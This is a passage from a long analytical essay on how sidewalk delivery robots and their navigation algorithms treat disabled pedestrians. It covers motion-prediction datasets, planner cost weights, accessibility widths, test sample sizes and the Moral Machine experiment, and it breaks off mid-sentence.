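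These results partly support the claim Treviranus heard about her friend, that the model would improve with more images. Relevant data did help, but the models that started with Motion-X did worse on most of these measures than those trained on BlindWays alone, even though they had trained on far more movement. A developer therefore can't assume that adding a few hours of disabled people's movement to a large general dataset will fix the problem.

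Another experiment was closer to what a robot has to do. Kim and colleagues gave models half a second of someone's movement and had them predict the next 9.5 seconds. The most accurate model, MDN, had an average error of 0.45, about 30% lower than the 0.64 error from assuming that the person would freeze. MotionGPT's error was 3.01, nearly five times that of the freeze assumption, though MotionGPT generally does badly at this kind of task.

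These figures support only limited conclusions. No sighted people walked the routes, so we can't tell how much worse the models do with blind pedestrians than with sighted ones. The models also received a written description of what the person was doing, which a robot on the street wouldn't have. And the errors seem to be mainly in posture. Someone walking normally covers more than ten metres in 9.5 seconds, yet assuming that the person froze gave a final error of only 0.87, presumably in metres. BlindWays is better evidence that general datasets leave out how people handle a cane than that a robot would misjudge where a blind person will be.

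### Ten degrees off a straight line

A robot chooses its path partly by predicting where people will be in a few seconds. The simplest prediction is that they will keep going in the same direction at the same speed. This works for many commuters, but Kim and colleagues describe how it can fail for blind people, who may veer in open spaces, step into the road to get round a parked truck, or stop to feel for the edge of a kerb. Many don't face the road before they start to cross, so a robot can't rely on the direction of their bodies to predict what they will do next.

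Small differences in direction soon add up. Suppose a robot plans to pass a blind woman with 60 centimetres between them, on the assumption that she will walk straight ahead. If she veers towards it by ten degrees, then after five metres she will be off her expected line by

5 × sin 10° ≈ 0.87 metres

She would then be in the robot's way. A sighted person who drifted like this would probably notice the robot and correct her course, but the blind woman may not know it is there.

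A slow start can be just as misleading. If a man with a cane spends three seconds finding the kerb ramp after the light changes, software that relies on people setting off promptly may predict that he isn't crossing and send the robot down the ramp just as he steps forward. Better labels wouldn't necessarily prevent this. After the collision with Chaney, Serve said its robot had misjudged where he was going, not that it had failed to detect his scooter.

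### Recognising disability or being careful with everyone

Operators could have their robots try to recognise disabled people and adapt to them, or make the robots equally careful around everybody. The best argument for recognition is that people need different things, and a robot can't do all of them at once. A wheelchair user may need it to reverse out of a narrow gap, while a blind person may mainly need to hear it. A robot that made noise around everyone would annoy a lot of people.

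Recognition can also provide help that would be impractical to give everyone. Ni and colleagues designed traffic lights that stay green for up to six seconds longer when a camera detects someone with a wheelchair, crutches, a rollator or a walking stick. For someone with a white cane, the extra time is up to eight seconds and the audible signal gets louder. Adding eight seconds for pedestrians to every 90-second cycle would use nearly 9% of the cycle, mostly when nobody needed the extra time. With recognition, the city adds the time only when someone needs it, and that person doesn't have to carry a special device or ask for help.

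The drawback is that a machine classifies people's bodies as they go about their business. Moura points out that disabled people already face a lot of surveillance, and that others may be able to identify them even from anonymised data. Trewin and colleagues note that developers need data about disabled people to build systems that work for them, but that collecting it can put those people at risk. Heat-sensing cameras help because they hide most facial features. They would protect Adam less, since anyone who knows him could probably recognise him from the way he moves. A robot could reduce the risk by deleting each label after a few seconds, but pedestrians would have to trust the operator to do this.

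Classifiers also make mistakes, especially about rare groups. Suppose a robot passes 1,000 people, ten of whom use canes. Its software recognises eight of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50 people. Only 8 of the roughly 58 people it flags, about 14%, use a cane. The false alarms do little harm if the robot gives those people more room. The two cane users it missed are in more danger, because the robot treats them as if they can see it.

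Being careful with everyone protects those two as well as people with disabilities that no camera could reliably detect, such as deafness. The operator doesn't need to collect pictures of disabled people or wait for a better dataset. The robot still has to detect people, but it doesn't have to guess what disabilities they have.

Slowing down for everyone makes trips longer. Suppose a robot normally travels at 1.5 metres per second and slows to half that for four metres whenever it passes someone. Each encounter adds about 2.7 seconds. If the robot passes 60 people on a one-kilometre trip, the trip takes about 13 minutes and 45 seconds instead of 11 minutes, so the customer's lunch arrives less than three minutes late. On a very crowded street, the robot would travel at half speed the whole way and take about 22 minutes. These numbers are invented, but if they are roughly right, the delay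 would be acceptable on most sidewalks. It would be harder to justify for a car on a fast road. Slowing down also doesn't help somebody who needs the robot to get off a ramp.

The two approaches are compatible if recognition can only make a robot more careful. An operator would first choose behaviour that is safe around someone who can't see the robot or step aside, and use it with everyone. If the robot recognised a wheelchair or a white cane, it could reverse sooner or announce itself, but classifying someone as not disabled would never make it speed up or pass more closely. A disabled person whom the robot failed to recognise would miss some extra help but still have the basic protection. The privacy problem would remain, but it would be smaller because the operator could reserve recognition for the few situations where it makes a real difference.

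American disability organisations want cars to do something like recognise disabled pedestrians. The American Council of the Blind's *Draft Disability Access in AVs and Motor Vehicles Bill* would give regulators up to eight years to write a rule ensuring that automated driving systems "detect and respond to disabled pedestrians". The Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities (2026) has asked Congress to require vehicles to be able to detect people who use wheelchairs or service animals. A car could arguably meet such a requirement without labelling anyone as disabled, as long as it reliably detects these pedestrians and leaves them enough time and room.

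To check this, a regulator would need to know which pedestrians in its tests were disabled, even if the car didn't identify them as disabled. It could pay people with canes and guide dogs to take part, as Kim and colleagues did, recruit wheelchair users as well, and publish the results for each group. In 2017 Treviranus announced a similar effort, a competition in which universities and colleges would write secret tests for machine learning systems, based on unusual requests and situations. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for a developer to pass by training a system on one unusual pedestrian, such as the friend who travels backwards, without preparing it for others.

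## A narrow sidewalk: how a navigation algorithm weighs the people it meets

A robot that recognises everyone around it correctly still has to decide where to go. Two pieces of software usually share the job. A global planner draws the whole route on a map, and a local planner steers the robot through the next few seconds, past whoever happens to be there. Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, sort local planners mainly into those that compare possible paths, those that treat people and obstacles as forces pushing the robot away, and those that learn from data. Comparing paths is the easiest method to follow. The software repeats four steps:

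1. It lists speeds and turning rates that the robot could adopt now.
2. It predicts where each of these would take the robot over the next few seconds, and where the people nearby will be by then.
3. It gives each path a cost.
4. It follows the cheapest path for a fraction of a second, then starts again.

Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026), in *RESONATE*, tested several planners on a small wheeled robot in Turin, and the robot's computer ran them 20 times a second. In simplified form, the cost in step 3 is a weighted sum:

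cost = a × delay + b × collision risk + c × discomfort

Delay is how much later the robot will reach its destination. Discomfort usually means how close the robot comes to people. One version in Turin put a higher penalty on the area in front of each person, so that the robot avoided cutting across their path. Another added up imaginary forces between the robot and the people around it.

Suppose a robot meets someone on a narrow path. Its planner charges 1 point per second of delay, 10 points per percentage point of collision risk, and 2 points for each second spent within 1.2 metres of the person. With invented figures, the comparison might look like this:

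| Path | Delay | Collision risk | Time within 1.2 m | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 0 s | 5% | 4 s | 0 + 50 + 8 = 58 |
| Stop until the person has gone by | 5 s | 0.1% | 3 s | 5 + 1 + 6 = 12 |
| Back up to a wider spot | 40 s | 0.2% | 0 s | 40 + 2 + 0 = 42 |

The robot stops. If the other person is walking, she edges past and the robot loses the predicted five seconds. If she uses a wheelchair and can't get by, the prediction was wrong, and neither of them can continue until one backs up. If she gives up and turns round, the robot's path is clear and she is no longer within 1.2 metres, so the formula, which doesn't count the time she loses, gives going forward a lower penalty.

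A planner also can't choose a path that isn't on its list. Trepella and colleagues limited their robot to speeds between 0 and 0.6 metres per second, so it could turn but not reverse.

### Who sets the weights

The operator's engineers normally choose a, b and c by adjusting them until the robot behaves acceptably in tests. Customers have some indirect influence on a, because late deliveries cost the company money. The World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* (2025) says the software has to evaluate both the urgency of the cargo and whether the approaching person is elderly or disabled. The operator can easily enter the urgency when it takes the order, but the robot has to guess age and disability from its camera images, with the errors that the Montréal tests revealed.

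A public authority can set some of the numbers a navigation algorithm uses. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), an overview of robots in public areas, defines a "shy distance" as the minimum distance, set by an authority, that a robot must attempt to keep from bystanders. Other distances can be multiples of it. For example, a robot following a person might have to stay three shy distances behind, while two robots could pass each other at half a shy distance. An authority could presumably require extra room around wheelchairs in the same way, though the shy distance is not a hard constraint, since a robot only has to attempt to keep it.

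Some navigation software learns its weights by imitating people. Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021), in *From Learning to Relearning*, warn that a robot trained this way can copy people's discrimination as well as their courtesy. If pedestrians in the training data rarely made room for wheelchair users, the robot would learn not to either. Hurtado and colleagues also found no standard definition or measure of fairness for navigation software.

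The most widely endorsed account of what the formula should contain is *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino et al., 2023), whose authors come from more than a dozen universities and companies. It names eight principles, seven of which are goals to optimise alongside the robot's task: safety, comfort, legibility (movement that reveals where the robot is going), politeness, social competence, understanding others, and taking the initiative to resolve a standoff. The eighth, context, determines how much each of the others counts. For example, a robot rushing an emergency drug to a hospital doctor may be less polite than one bringing the post. Francis and colleagues say the question of how best to weight the various measures of a robot's performance "remains open".

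### Whether a robot and a wheelchair fit

The U.S. Access Board's *Public Right-of-Way Accessibility Guidelines* (PROWAG) require a clear width of at least 48 inches (122 cm) on pedestrian routes. Routes narrower than 60 inches (152 cm) must have passing spaces at least 60 inches square, no more than 200 feet (61 metres) apart. The guidelines don't mention delivery robots.

A Starship robot is about 57 cm wide. *SAATT Nav* (2026), which simulates a self-driving wheelchair, models the chair as a disc 80 cm across. That is a plausible width for a large one, since the older federal guidelines described by Corada let an accessible route narrow to 32 inches (81 cm) at a doorway. Side by side, the robot and the wheelchair need

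57 + 80 = 137 cm

The robot and the wheelchair can't pass each other on a route of the minimum width, which is 15 cm too narrow. To get by, the wheelchair would have to be less than 65 cm wide, including its user's hands and elbows. In a passing space they fit with 15 cm to spare if the robot stands right at the edge and the wheelchair user steers accurately, but a shy distance of even 20 cm would rule this out. Pennsylvania allows robots up to 32 inches (81 cm) wide. A robot that wide would not fit beside the wheelchair even in a passing space, because together they need 161 cm.

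Curb ramps must also be at least 122 cm wide, not counting any sloping sides. A Starship robot at one edge of such a ramp leaves 65 cm clear, and in the middle it leaves about 32 cm on each side. So an 80 cm wheelchair can't get through a ramp of the minimum width, wherever the robot stands on it.

If the robot and the wheelchair meet between passing spaces, one of them has to go back. The robot should do it, but it would be better for the robot to detect the conflict early and wait at a passing space. If they enter opposite ends of a 61-metre stretch, each travelling at 1.5 metres per second, they meet after about 20 seconds. A planner that looks three seconds ahead can't detect the conflict until they are nine metres apart, by which time the robot may have to reverse 30 metres. A proposal on BSI's *ISO/NP TS 4448-3 (Ed 2) Intelligent transport systems* page describes planning horizons of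 two or three seconds as "algorithmic myopia" and would require robots to look further ahead.

These are the widths PROWAG specifies, and many real sidewalks will be narrower. The U.S. Department of Transportation has adopted the guidelines for new and altered transit stops. The Justice Department must also adopt them before anyone can enforce them generally under the ADA. It had not done so by 20 February 2026, when seven members of Congress asked it for an update in a letter (Office of Rep. Hayes, 2026).

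### Two hundred people at a curb ramp

Engineers also have to choose between whole policies, such as where a robot should wait for the lights to change. Suppose that under policy A it waits on the curb ramp. Of the next 200 people to cross, 199 are walking and lose one second each as they step round it. One uses a wheelchair and loses 180 seconds going to another ramp. Under policy B, the robot waits on the sidewalk beside the ramp, where it is slightly in everybody's way, and all 200 people lose two seconds. The average delays are

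A: (199 × 1 + 180) / 200 ≈ 1.9 seconds

B: (200 × 2) / 200 = 2 seconds

An engineer who minimises the average delay picks A. A also has the lower median delay, at one second against two, and the lower 99th percentile, which engineers often check to catch bad cases. B is better only on the longest delay, which is 2 seconds against 180 for A.

One remedy is to give the wheelchair user's delay a larger weight, w. Policy B then has the lower total if

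178 × w > number of walkers

With 199 walkers, giving the wheelchair user a slight priority, any weight above about 1.12, changes the decision. But the weight needed depends on how rare wheelchair users are. If only one person in 20,000 uses a wheelchair, the weight has to be above 112. Wheelchair users may be rare on a street because robots or broken paving have driven them away, and a fixed weight would then protect the remaining ones less. The UK Supreme Court's bus case supports giving priority to the person with greater need, but it doesn't set the weight. The robot also has to recognise a wheelchair before it can apply the weight.

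If the algorithm squares each delay before adding them up, it doesn't need to recognise who is waiting. A wait of 180 seconds then counts 32,400 times as much as a wait of one second. Policy A scores 32,599 and policy B scores 800, so the algorithm chooses B. But squaring can also fail if enough people each gain a little. In this example, that happens once there are about 10,800 walkers for every wheelchair user. There is also no obvious reason to square the delays instead of cubing them.

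| Rule | One wheelchair user in 200 people | One in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average delay | A | A |
| The same, with the wheelchair user's delay counted ten times | B | A |
| Lowest average of squared delays | B | A |
| Shortest worst delay | B | B |
| Never stand on a curb ramp someone is approaching | B | B |

### A robot that only considers the worst case

A worst-case objective selects the policy whose longest delay is shortest, so it selects B however many walkers there are. But no other delay affects the choice. A policy C that delayed all 200 people by 179 seconds would rank above A, whose longest delay is 180 seconds. Choosing C over A would save the wheelchair user one second and add almost ten hours to the walkers' combined delay.

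It is also hard to apply to predictions, because something terrible is nearly always possible. Someone walking at 1.3 metres per second could be anywhere within about four metres of her current position three seconds later. She will almost certainly keep going straight, but a planner that guards against everything she might do has to stay out of a circle eight metres across, which covers the full width of most sidewalks. With a few more people around, no path is safe enough and the robot freezes, which Francis and colleagues cite as an example of a common difficulty. A frozen robot rarely hits anyone, but on a path 122 cm wide it blocks wheelchairs until the crowd clears.

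Many navigation planners keep the robot from freezing by assuming that people will cooperate. Trepella and colleagues tested one called optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, which assumes that each party will do a share of the dodging. This is reasonable for most walkers, but a blind man who doesn't know the robot is there won't do his share, and a wheelchair user may not have room to. The algorithm therefore relies on accommodation work from the people the robot meets.

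### A rule about ramps

To apply a hard constraint, the planner deletes every path that breaks it before comparing the rest. The rule "Never stand on a curb ramp someone is approaching" removes policy A. In this example, the constraint delays each walker by one second.

An engineer who programs a robot to leave a ramp when a wheelchair user approaches has to define "approaching". If the robot needs two seconds to drive off the ramp, it must start when a wheelchair moving at 1.5 metres per second is still at least three metres away, and preferably farther. It must also distinguish people heading for the ramp from people walking past it, which is difficult on a busy corner. A stricter rule, never to wait on a ramp, is simpler. The robot drives onto the ramp only when it can continue across the road, so it doesn't have to predict what anyone will do.

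Constraints can also conflict. Suppose a robot is halfway across a road when someone rolls onto the ramp ahead. The robot mustn't stop on the ramp, stop in the road, or come too close to a person. No path satisfies all three constraints, so a planner that deletes forbidden paths has none left, and the robot stops in traffic. Engineers can prevent most of these cases by having the robot check the far ramp before it sets off. For the rest, they need to rank the constraints in advance and have the robot alert a human supervisor.

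The most serious limitation is that a constraint covers only the situations engineers anticipated. This one doesn't help a wheelchair user who meets a robot between two passing spaces. A second constraint could require robots to give way there, but a robot with a constraint for every possible difficulty will freeze more often. It is sensible to use constraints for the few situations that can leave a person in the road or with no way through, and squared delays for ordinary inconvenience.

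### What researchers measure

Francis and colleagues define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goal while adjusting its behaviour so that "the experience of agents around the robot is not degraded". The definition doesn't specify whether this means each person's experience or everyone's on average. Policy A does well if it means the average, but badly if it means each person's experience.

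Most of their 19 recommended metrics describe the robot, such as whether it arrived, how long it took, and how smoothly it moved. People appear mainly as things it might hit or get too close to. A robot that waits motionless on a ramp has no collisions and makes no jerky movements, so policy A would score well. One exception is "aggregated time", which measures how long a chosen group takes to reach their goals. A researcher who chose wheelchair users as the group would find the 180 seconds.

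Francis and colleagues recognise that averages can mislead, and they recommend publishing histograms or other information about the distribution, especially for safety. A histogram for policy A would show a tall bar at one second and a single case at 180. That is much better than an average of 1.9, but without a label nobody would know that the outlier was a wheelchair user, and an engineer might take it for a recording error.

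Francis and colleagues also explain how testers can hide a robot's faults without meaning to. Some researchers reported that robots with a good record around their developers then collided with visitors, probably because the developers had learned, without noticing, to keep out of the way. Francis and colleagues warn that relying on students as test subjects can also bias results, and they acknowledge that people with different abilities may need different treatment from a robot. But none of their 33 guidelines for real-world studies, metrics, scenarios, benchmarks and datasets requires researchers to include disabled participants or to report results for them separately.

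The standard scenarios can also leave out the difficult encounters. In "frontal approach", one of the most common, a robot and a person meet head-on in a space wide enough for them to pass. This definition excludes a robot meeting a wheelchair user on a 122 cm sidewalk. "Narrow doorway" is closer to that situation, and its ideal outcome is that nobody is obstructed.

Many benchmarks replace people with simulated pedestrians. Some of these are just moving cylinders, which can slide sideways, unlike a wheelchair. One benchmark, HuNavSim, gives its pedestrians attitudes such as curiosity, fear and aggression. Another, CrowdBot, includes a wheelchair, but as one of the robots rather than as a pedestrian.

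### Benchmarks since 2025

*TAGA* (2025) criticises existing crowd benchmarks for simulating pedestrians as identical agents who all prefer the same speed. It adds groups of people who walk together and measures the share of time a robot spends inside a group. This is an improvement because friends walking together are no longer treated as interchangeable individuals, and the same method could add people who move slowly or need room to turn.

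Other recent work has mostly made the surroundings more realistic. *SocialNav* (2025) reconstructs nine real places, including parks and streets, and adds digital humans at random. *Learning to Navigate Socially Through Proactive Risk Perception* (2025) describes an entry in an international competition that used detailed simulated interiors. *NavIsaacLab* (2026) scores robots on safety, efficiency and social compliance, but leaves pedestrians with different body types to future work.

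Trepella and colleagues instead used real people to compare eight versions of planning software in eight situations, such as passing and crossing, repeating each combination five times for a total of 320 runs. The dynamic window approach, a long-established method of comparing paths, was the most reliable when they combined it with the extra penalty in front of people. A newer planner that took the imaginary forces into account struck the best balance between robustness, efficiency and participants' opinions. This is good evidence about which software suits the 30 volunteers they tested, who were aged 20 to 40. Trepella and colleagues report their sex, age and familiarity with robots, but not whether any were disabled.

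The set-up also made some problems impossible to observe. Cameras on the walls gave the robot everybody's position to within millimetres, so it never had to recognise anyone. A run ended after 60 seconds if the robot hadn't reached its goal, so nobody could have lost 180 seconds. The social measurements are averages over all the runs, so they don't show what happened in any single run.

Singamaneni and colleagues think a socially aware robot should detect people and put their safety first, avoid disturbing them, show where it is going, and resolve conflicts considerately, even at the expense of its own task. They find that most research has concentrated on all of these except resolving conflicts, which a robot has to do when it meets someone in a wheelchair on a narrow sidewalk.

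### The unfinished standard

ISO's overview of robots in public areas, Part 1 of the planned ISO 4448 series, explicitly includes non-users by defining a bystander as someone near a robot who is uninvolved, inattentive, unprotected or untrained. ISO also insists that robots have no social rights, even where traffic law gives them right of way. On that view, Pennsylvania's classification of robots as pedestrians sets rules for drivers and operators but gives a robot no claim against a wheelchair user.

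Part 1 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. The parts that could set requirements are still at an early stage. In November 2025, ISO closed comments on a working draft of Part 2, which covers how the robots would operate. Work on the longer planning horizons in Part 3 began on 4 May 2026, according to DIN's *Intelligent transport systems* project page. Part 5, on where robots may go, was still a proposal in July 2026. ISO registered Part 7, on how robots should behave on footpaths, as a proposal in May 2024.

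Neither the main guidelines nor the published part of the standard requires tests with disabled people or separate results for them, and the recent benchmarks do not seem to either. The committee could still add both requirements to Part 7. A city that wants them sooner would have to put them in its permits.

### Three hundred encounters

Such a requirement should also specify how many encounters to test, because a small test can make a dangerous robot look safe. Let a failure mean that the robot forces someone to back up or leave the sidewalk, and let p be the chance of this in any one encounter. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that a spotless test leaves plausible, statisticians set this chance at 5%:

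(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 encounters can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. If she sees one failure, she needs about 475 encounters in total to reach the same conclusion.

Francis and colleagues suggest at least 30 trials for a real robot as a rule of thumb. If all 30 go well, the failure rate could still be almost 10%. Each planner in Turin had 40 runs, so even with a perfect record, its failure rate could have been as high as about 7%. For the five runs in each situation, that limit rises to 45%. These sample sizes are adequate for comparing two planners' typical behaviour, but not for showing that either is safe.

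The 300 encounters have to be with the group in question. If wheelchair users are 1% of passers-by, a company that tests its robot on random passers-by needs about 30,000 encounters to include 300 wheelchair users. A test of only 300 passers-by would include about three, and even if all three got past easily, the failure rate for wheelchair users could be as high as 63%.

Thirty thousand encounters is not many for a large fleet, which at 60 people per kilometre would reach that number after 500 kilometres of deliveries. But somebody has to identify the wheelchair users in the recordings and check what happened to them. This approach also tests whether the robot is dangerous on people who haven't agreed to take part.

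Recruiting people is safer and probably cheaper. If 30 wheelchair users each meet the robot ten times, at five minutes an encounter, the test takes 25 hours of their time. At $50 an hour, the rate the blind walkers in the BlindWays study earned, paying them would cost $1,250. Staff and equipment would cost more than that, but the total would still be small for a company that runs hundreds of robots.

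Ten encounters with one person are less informative than ten with different people, though. A robot may handle most wheelchairs well but fail every time with a particular kind, such as one with a long footrest. For that sort of failure, the sample size is 30 people, not 300 encounters, so even if the robot never failed in testing, almost one wheelchair user in ten could still have a chair it can't handle. Testers should therefore prefer many participants with varied equipment to a few who repeat the same encounter. They would also need separate samples of blind people, people who walk with canes or frames, and children, because the robot is likely to fail in different ways with each group.

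A 1% failure rate may be too high. A wheelchair user who meets two robots every working day has about 520 encounters a year, so she could expect to be blocked five times. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure, which is too many to stage for every group after every software update.

Operators don't need participants to check whether their robots obstruct the sidewalk. They can use a robot's location and a map of the sidewalk to calculate how much clear width it leaves each time it stops. A company could report how often this is less than 36 inches, and how often its robots stop on a ramp. A fleet would record thousands of stops in a few days. This check wouldn't show whether a blind pedestrian heard the robot, or whether a wheelchair user felt safe passing it. But it would have flagged the robot on Forbes Avenue the first time it waited on the ramp,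 even if nobody in a wheelchair had been trying to cross.

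## The Moral Machine: asking the public whom a vehicle should spare

Engineers usually choose a planner's weights themselves, but they could ask the public instead. The largest attempt to collect public preferences for a machine in public space was the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. A team based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched it in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed nearly 40 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

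### Choosing who dies

In each dilemma, a car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills one group of characters, and if it swerves, it kills another. Each group has one to five characters, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. The dilemmas vary nine things: whether the characters are humans or pets, how many there are, their age, gender, fitness and social status, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car has to swerve to spare the characters.

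Because the website mixed these features at random, Awad and colleagues could estimate how much each one mattered. They compared how often visitors spared characters with a feature and characters without it, averaging over everything else in the scene. For age, the difference was 0.49, which means that in a straight choice between young and old, visitors spared the young about three times in four (0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49).

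Only the preferences for humans over pets and for larger groups over smaller ones were stronger. In Awad and colleagues' plot of national results, the preference for sparing more people lies mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, and the preference for sparing people of higher status mostly between 0.2 and 0.5. Visitors spared a homeless person less often than any other human character except an old man, an old woman and a criminal. They spared a dog more often than the criminal. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall gave this as an example of an unethical choice.

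The preference for sparing people of higher status was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. Awad and colleagues suggest that everyday encounters with inequality may shape people's moral preferences, or that egalitarian norms may influence both inequality and those preferences. If the first explanation is right, an engineer who programmed a car to follow the average preference would put poor people at greater risk partly because their society already treated them worse.

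### Who was missing

The 20 characters included a baby in a stroller, a boy, a girl, a pregnant woman, an old man, an old woman and a homeless person, but nobody identified as disabled. The results therefore can't show whether the public would spare a wheelchair user. The car in the dilemmas also always identified everyone correctly, whereas the detectors in Montréal often classified cane users as ordinary pedestrians.

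The visitors had chosen to take part, and most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. Among those who gave their details, 27% were women. Awad and colleagues checked how much this mattered by reweighting the American answers to match the population's gender, age, income and education. The direction and order of the preferences stayed the same, except for the weak preference between pedestrians and passengers. The choice between those two groups was the closest the experiment came to comparing non-users with users, so the sample may matter most for the result most relevant to sidewalk robots. The six personal characteristics that Awad and colleagues analysed did not include disability.

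### Why Germany barred the choice

Germany's transport ministry had already asked a 14-member commission for rules on automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the commission, which included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. In unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 of the commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)", which would include disability.

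The commission drew on a ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court about a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state can't sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this treats them as mere instruments. On this view, a person's claim to protection doesn't depend on how many people value her life, so a majority vote can't remove it.

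The commission did accept that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It compared this to vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk even though it harms a few people who can't be identified in advance. A rule that reduces every road user's risk equally is in everyone's interests, including those of the people it later fails to save. A rule to spare the young doesn't reduce risk equally, and old people know in advance that it disadvantages them. If a car must hit either a young person or an old one, ignoring age could give each an even chance of being spared, whereas the rule gives the old person none.

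A rule favouring the young could be defended as treating people equally over their whole lives, since everyone is young before they are old. This is a serious argument about age, but it doesn't support sparing executives before homeless people, or non-disabled people before disabled people, because not everyone is an executive or non-disabled at some stage of life.

Rule 9 also forbids people who create the risks of travel from sacrificing people who are not involved. This principle suits delivery robots well, since they put non-users at risk. The rule bars a car from using disability to choose a victim, but a robot can still take account of disability to avoid an accident, for example by giving a wheelchair user extra room. Another of the commission's rules supports this, since it calls for vehicles to drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

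The commission's members reached no consensus on whether a car should save the larger number when several people are already in imminent danger. None of the members is listed as representing a disability organisation, so the experts who gave disabled people this protection may not have included any disabled people.

### What the answers are for

Awad and colleagues wrote that policymakers should know the public's preferences but need not follow them, and that the study's unrepresentative sample could not be "the final word". They asked the public because people may refuse to buy self-driving cars, or to tolerate them on the road, if the rules offend them. A government that gives children no priority, for example, should expect a backlash the first time a car kills a child to spare an adult. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, again describe surveys as a way to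 identify what citizens expect.

This is a reasonable use of the data, but buyers and bystanders may expect different things. Three of the Moral Machine researchers had earlier surveyed nearly 2,000 people, who thought a car should value passengers and pedestrians equally but would rather buy one that put its passengers first. A company that studies what sells will mostly learn what people want as buyers.

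Other researchers have since used the averages as a standard. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives language models 10,000 similar dilemmas and measures how far their nine preferences are from the human averages. A model that ignored age, as the German commission requires, would be at least 0.49 away, even if it matched on everything else. This distance is useful for describing a model, but a smaller distance doesn't make the model more ethical.

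*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) applies the country results to robots in dilemmas where nobody dies. It takes these scores from the Moral Machine's website:

| Preference for sparing | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Younger people | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| People of higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

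The website sets the country with the weakest preference to 0 and the strongest to 1, so the scores show only how countries compare. Japan's 0.00 means that its visitors had the weakest preference for sparing more people, not that they were indifferent to how many died. An engineer who read the scores as weights would build a robot for Japan that ignored how many people were at risk. It is also doubtful that people who would spare an executive in a crash want a robot to serve her first.

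### An option to treat people equally

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose who would die and could not say that the car should ignore age or status. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested the effect of this restriction on 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Among participants who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but in another group that could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% chose equal treatment. Most people also chose equal treatment regardless of age, fitness or status.

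A forced choice can hide a preference for ignoring status. Suppose 70 visitors out of 100 think status is irrelevant and decide on other grounds, so they spare executives and homeless people equally often. The other 30 always spare the executive. Executives then survive 65% of the time and homeless people 35%, which gives a preference of 0.30 for higher status. That is within the range of the national results, even though 70% of these visitors want the car to ignore status.

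In their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues objected to the wording of the answer options. The first two described killing someone, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They argued that the third would have been less attractive if it had said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had used more neutral wording in a second study, and support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. But it remained high for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%).

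Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 visitors who moved sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with equality in the middle. Most still favoured the young, but the most common answer for social status was equality. Each slider started at a position based on the visitor's earlier choices, which may have kept some answers close to those choices. This makes the shift on status more striking. Awad and colleagues accept that the original result may reflect a bias that people would not want a car to act on. The evidence on status therefore favours equality, while the public's view on age seems to depend on how researchers ask.

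### Fatal crashes and everyday yielding

Some critics think nobody should ask such questions. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* argues that the scenarios are too contrived to inform engineering or policy. Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* predicts that crashes that force a choice among victims will be remarkably rare once automated vehicles are good enough to replace human drivers. Awad and colleagues reply that society needs to agree on the rules in advance, however rare the cases are. Keeling's *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019) rejects four arguments for dismissing such cases, including the argument that they won't happen.

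Rare cases can test a principle, and the German rule came out of them, but they are much less helpful for setting a robot's everyday behaviour. Planetizen's *Macabre Ethical Dilemmas* points out that automated drivers must constantly decide how much risk to impose on others and how to balance safety against speed. A sidewalk robot may yield to dozens of people on one trip and never have to choose whom to kill. Someone who would save five lives rather than one hasn't necessarily agreed that a few seconds for each of 199 walkers should outweigh three minutes for a wheelchair user. To learn whether people agree, researchers would have to ask them about waiting, detours and blocked ramps.

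### How a small group loses

Even with better questions, the answers still have to be combined. Suppose 1,000 residents vote on whether delivery robots may wait on curb ramps. Slightly quicker deliveries are worth one point to each of 990 residents. The other ten use wheelchairs and would lose 150 points each. The proposal passes by 990 votes to 10, although the total loss is 1,500 points and the total gain only 990. A vote, like the Chicago ward survey, counts how many people prefer something but not how much it matters to them.

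Averaging people's priorities instead of their votes doesn't solve this. Noothigattu and colleagues, in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), used the answers of 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors to estimate the weights each person gave to different features, then combined the weights into one model. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed what averaging does to a minority. Suppose 90% of people care only about delay and 10% only about clear paths. The average gives delay a weight of 0.9 and clear paths a weight of 0.1, so when the two conflict, the minority wins only if its gain is more than nine times the majority's loss. In Feffer and colleagues' model, the share of disputes it wins is

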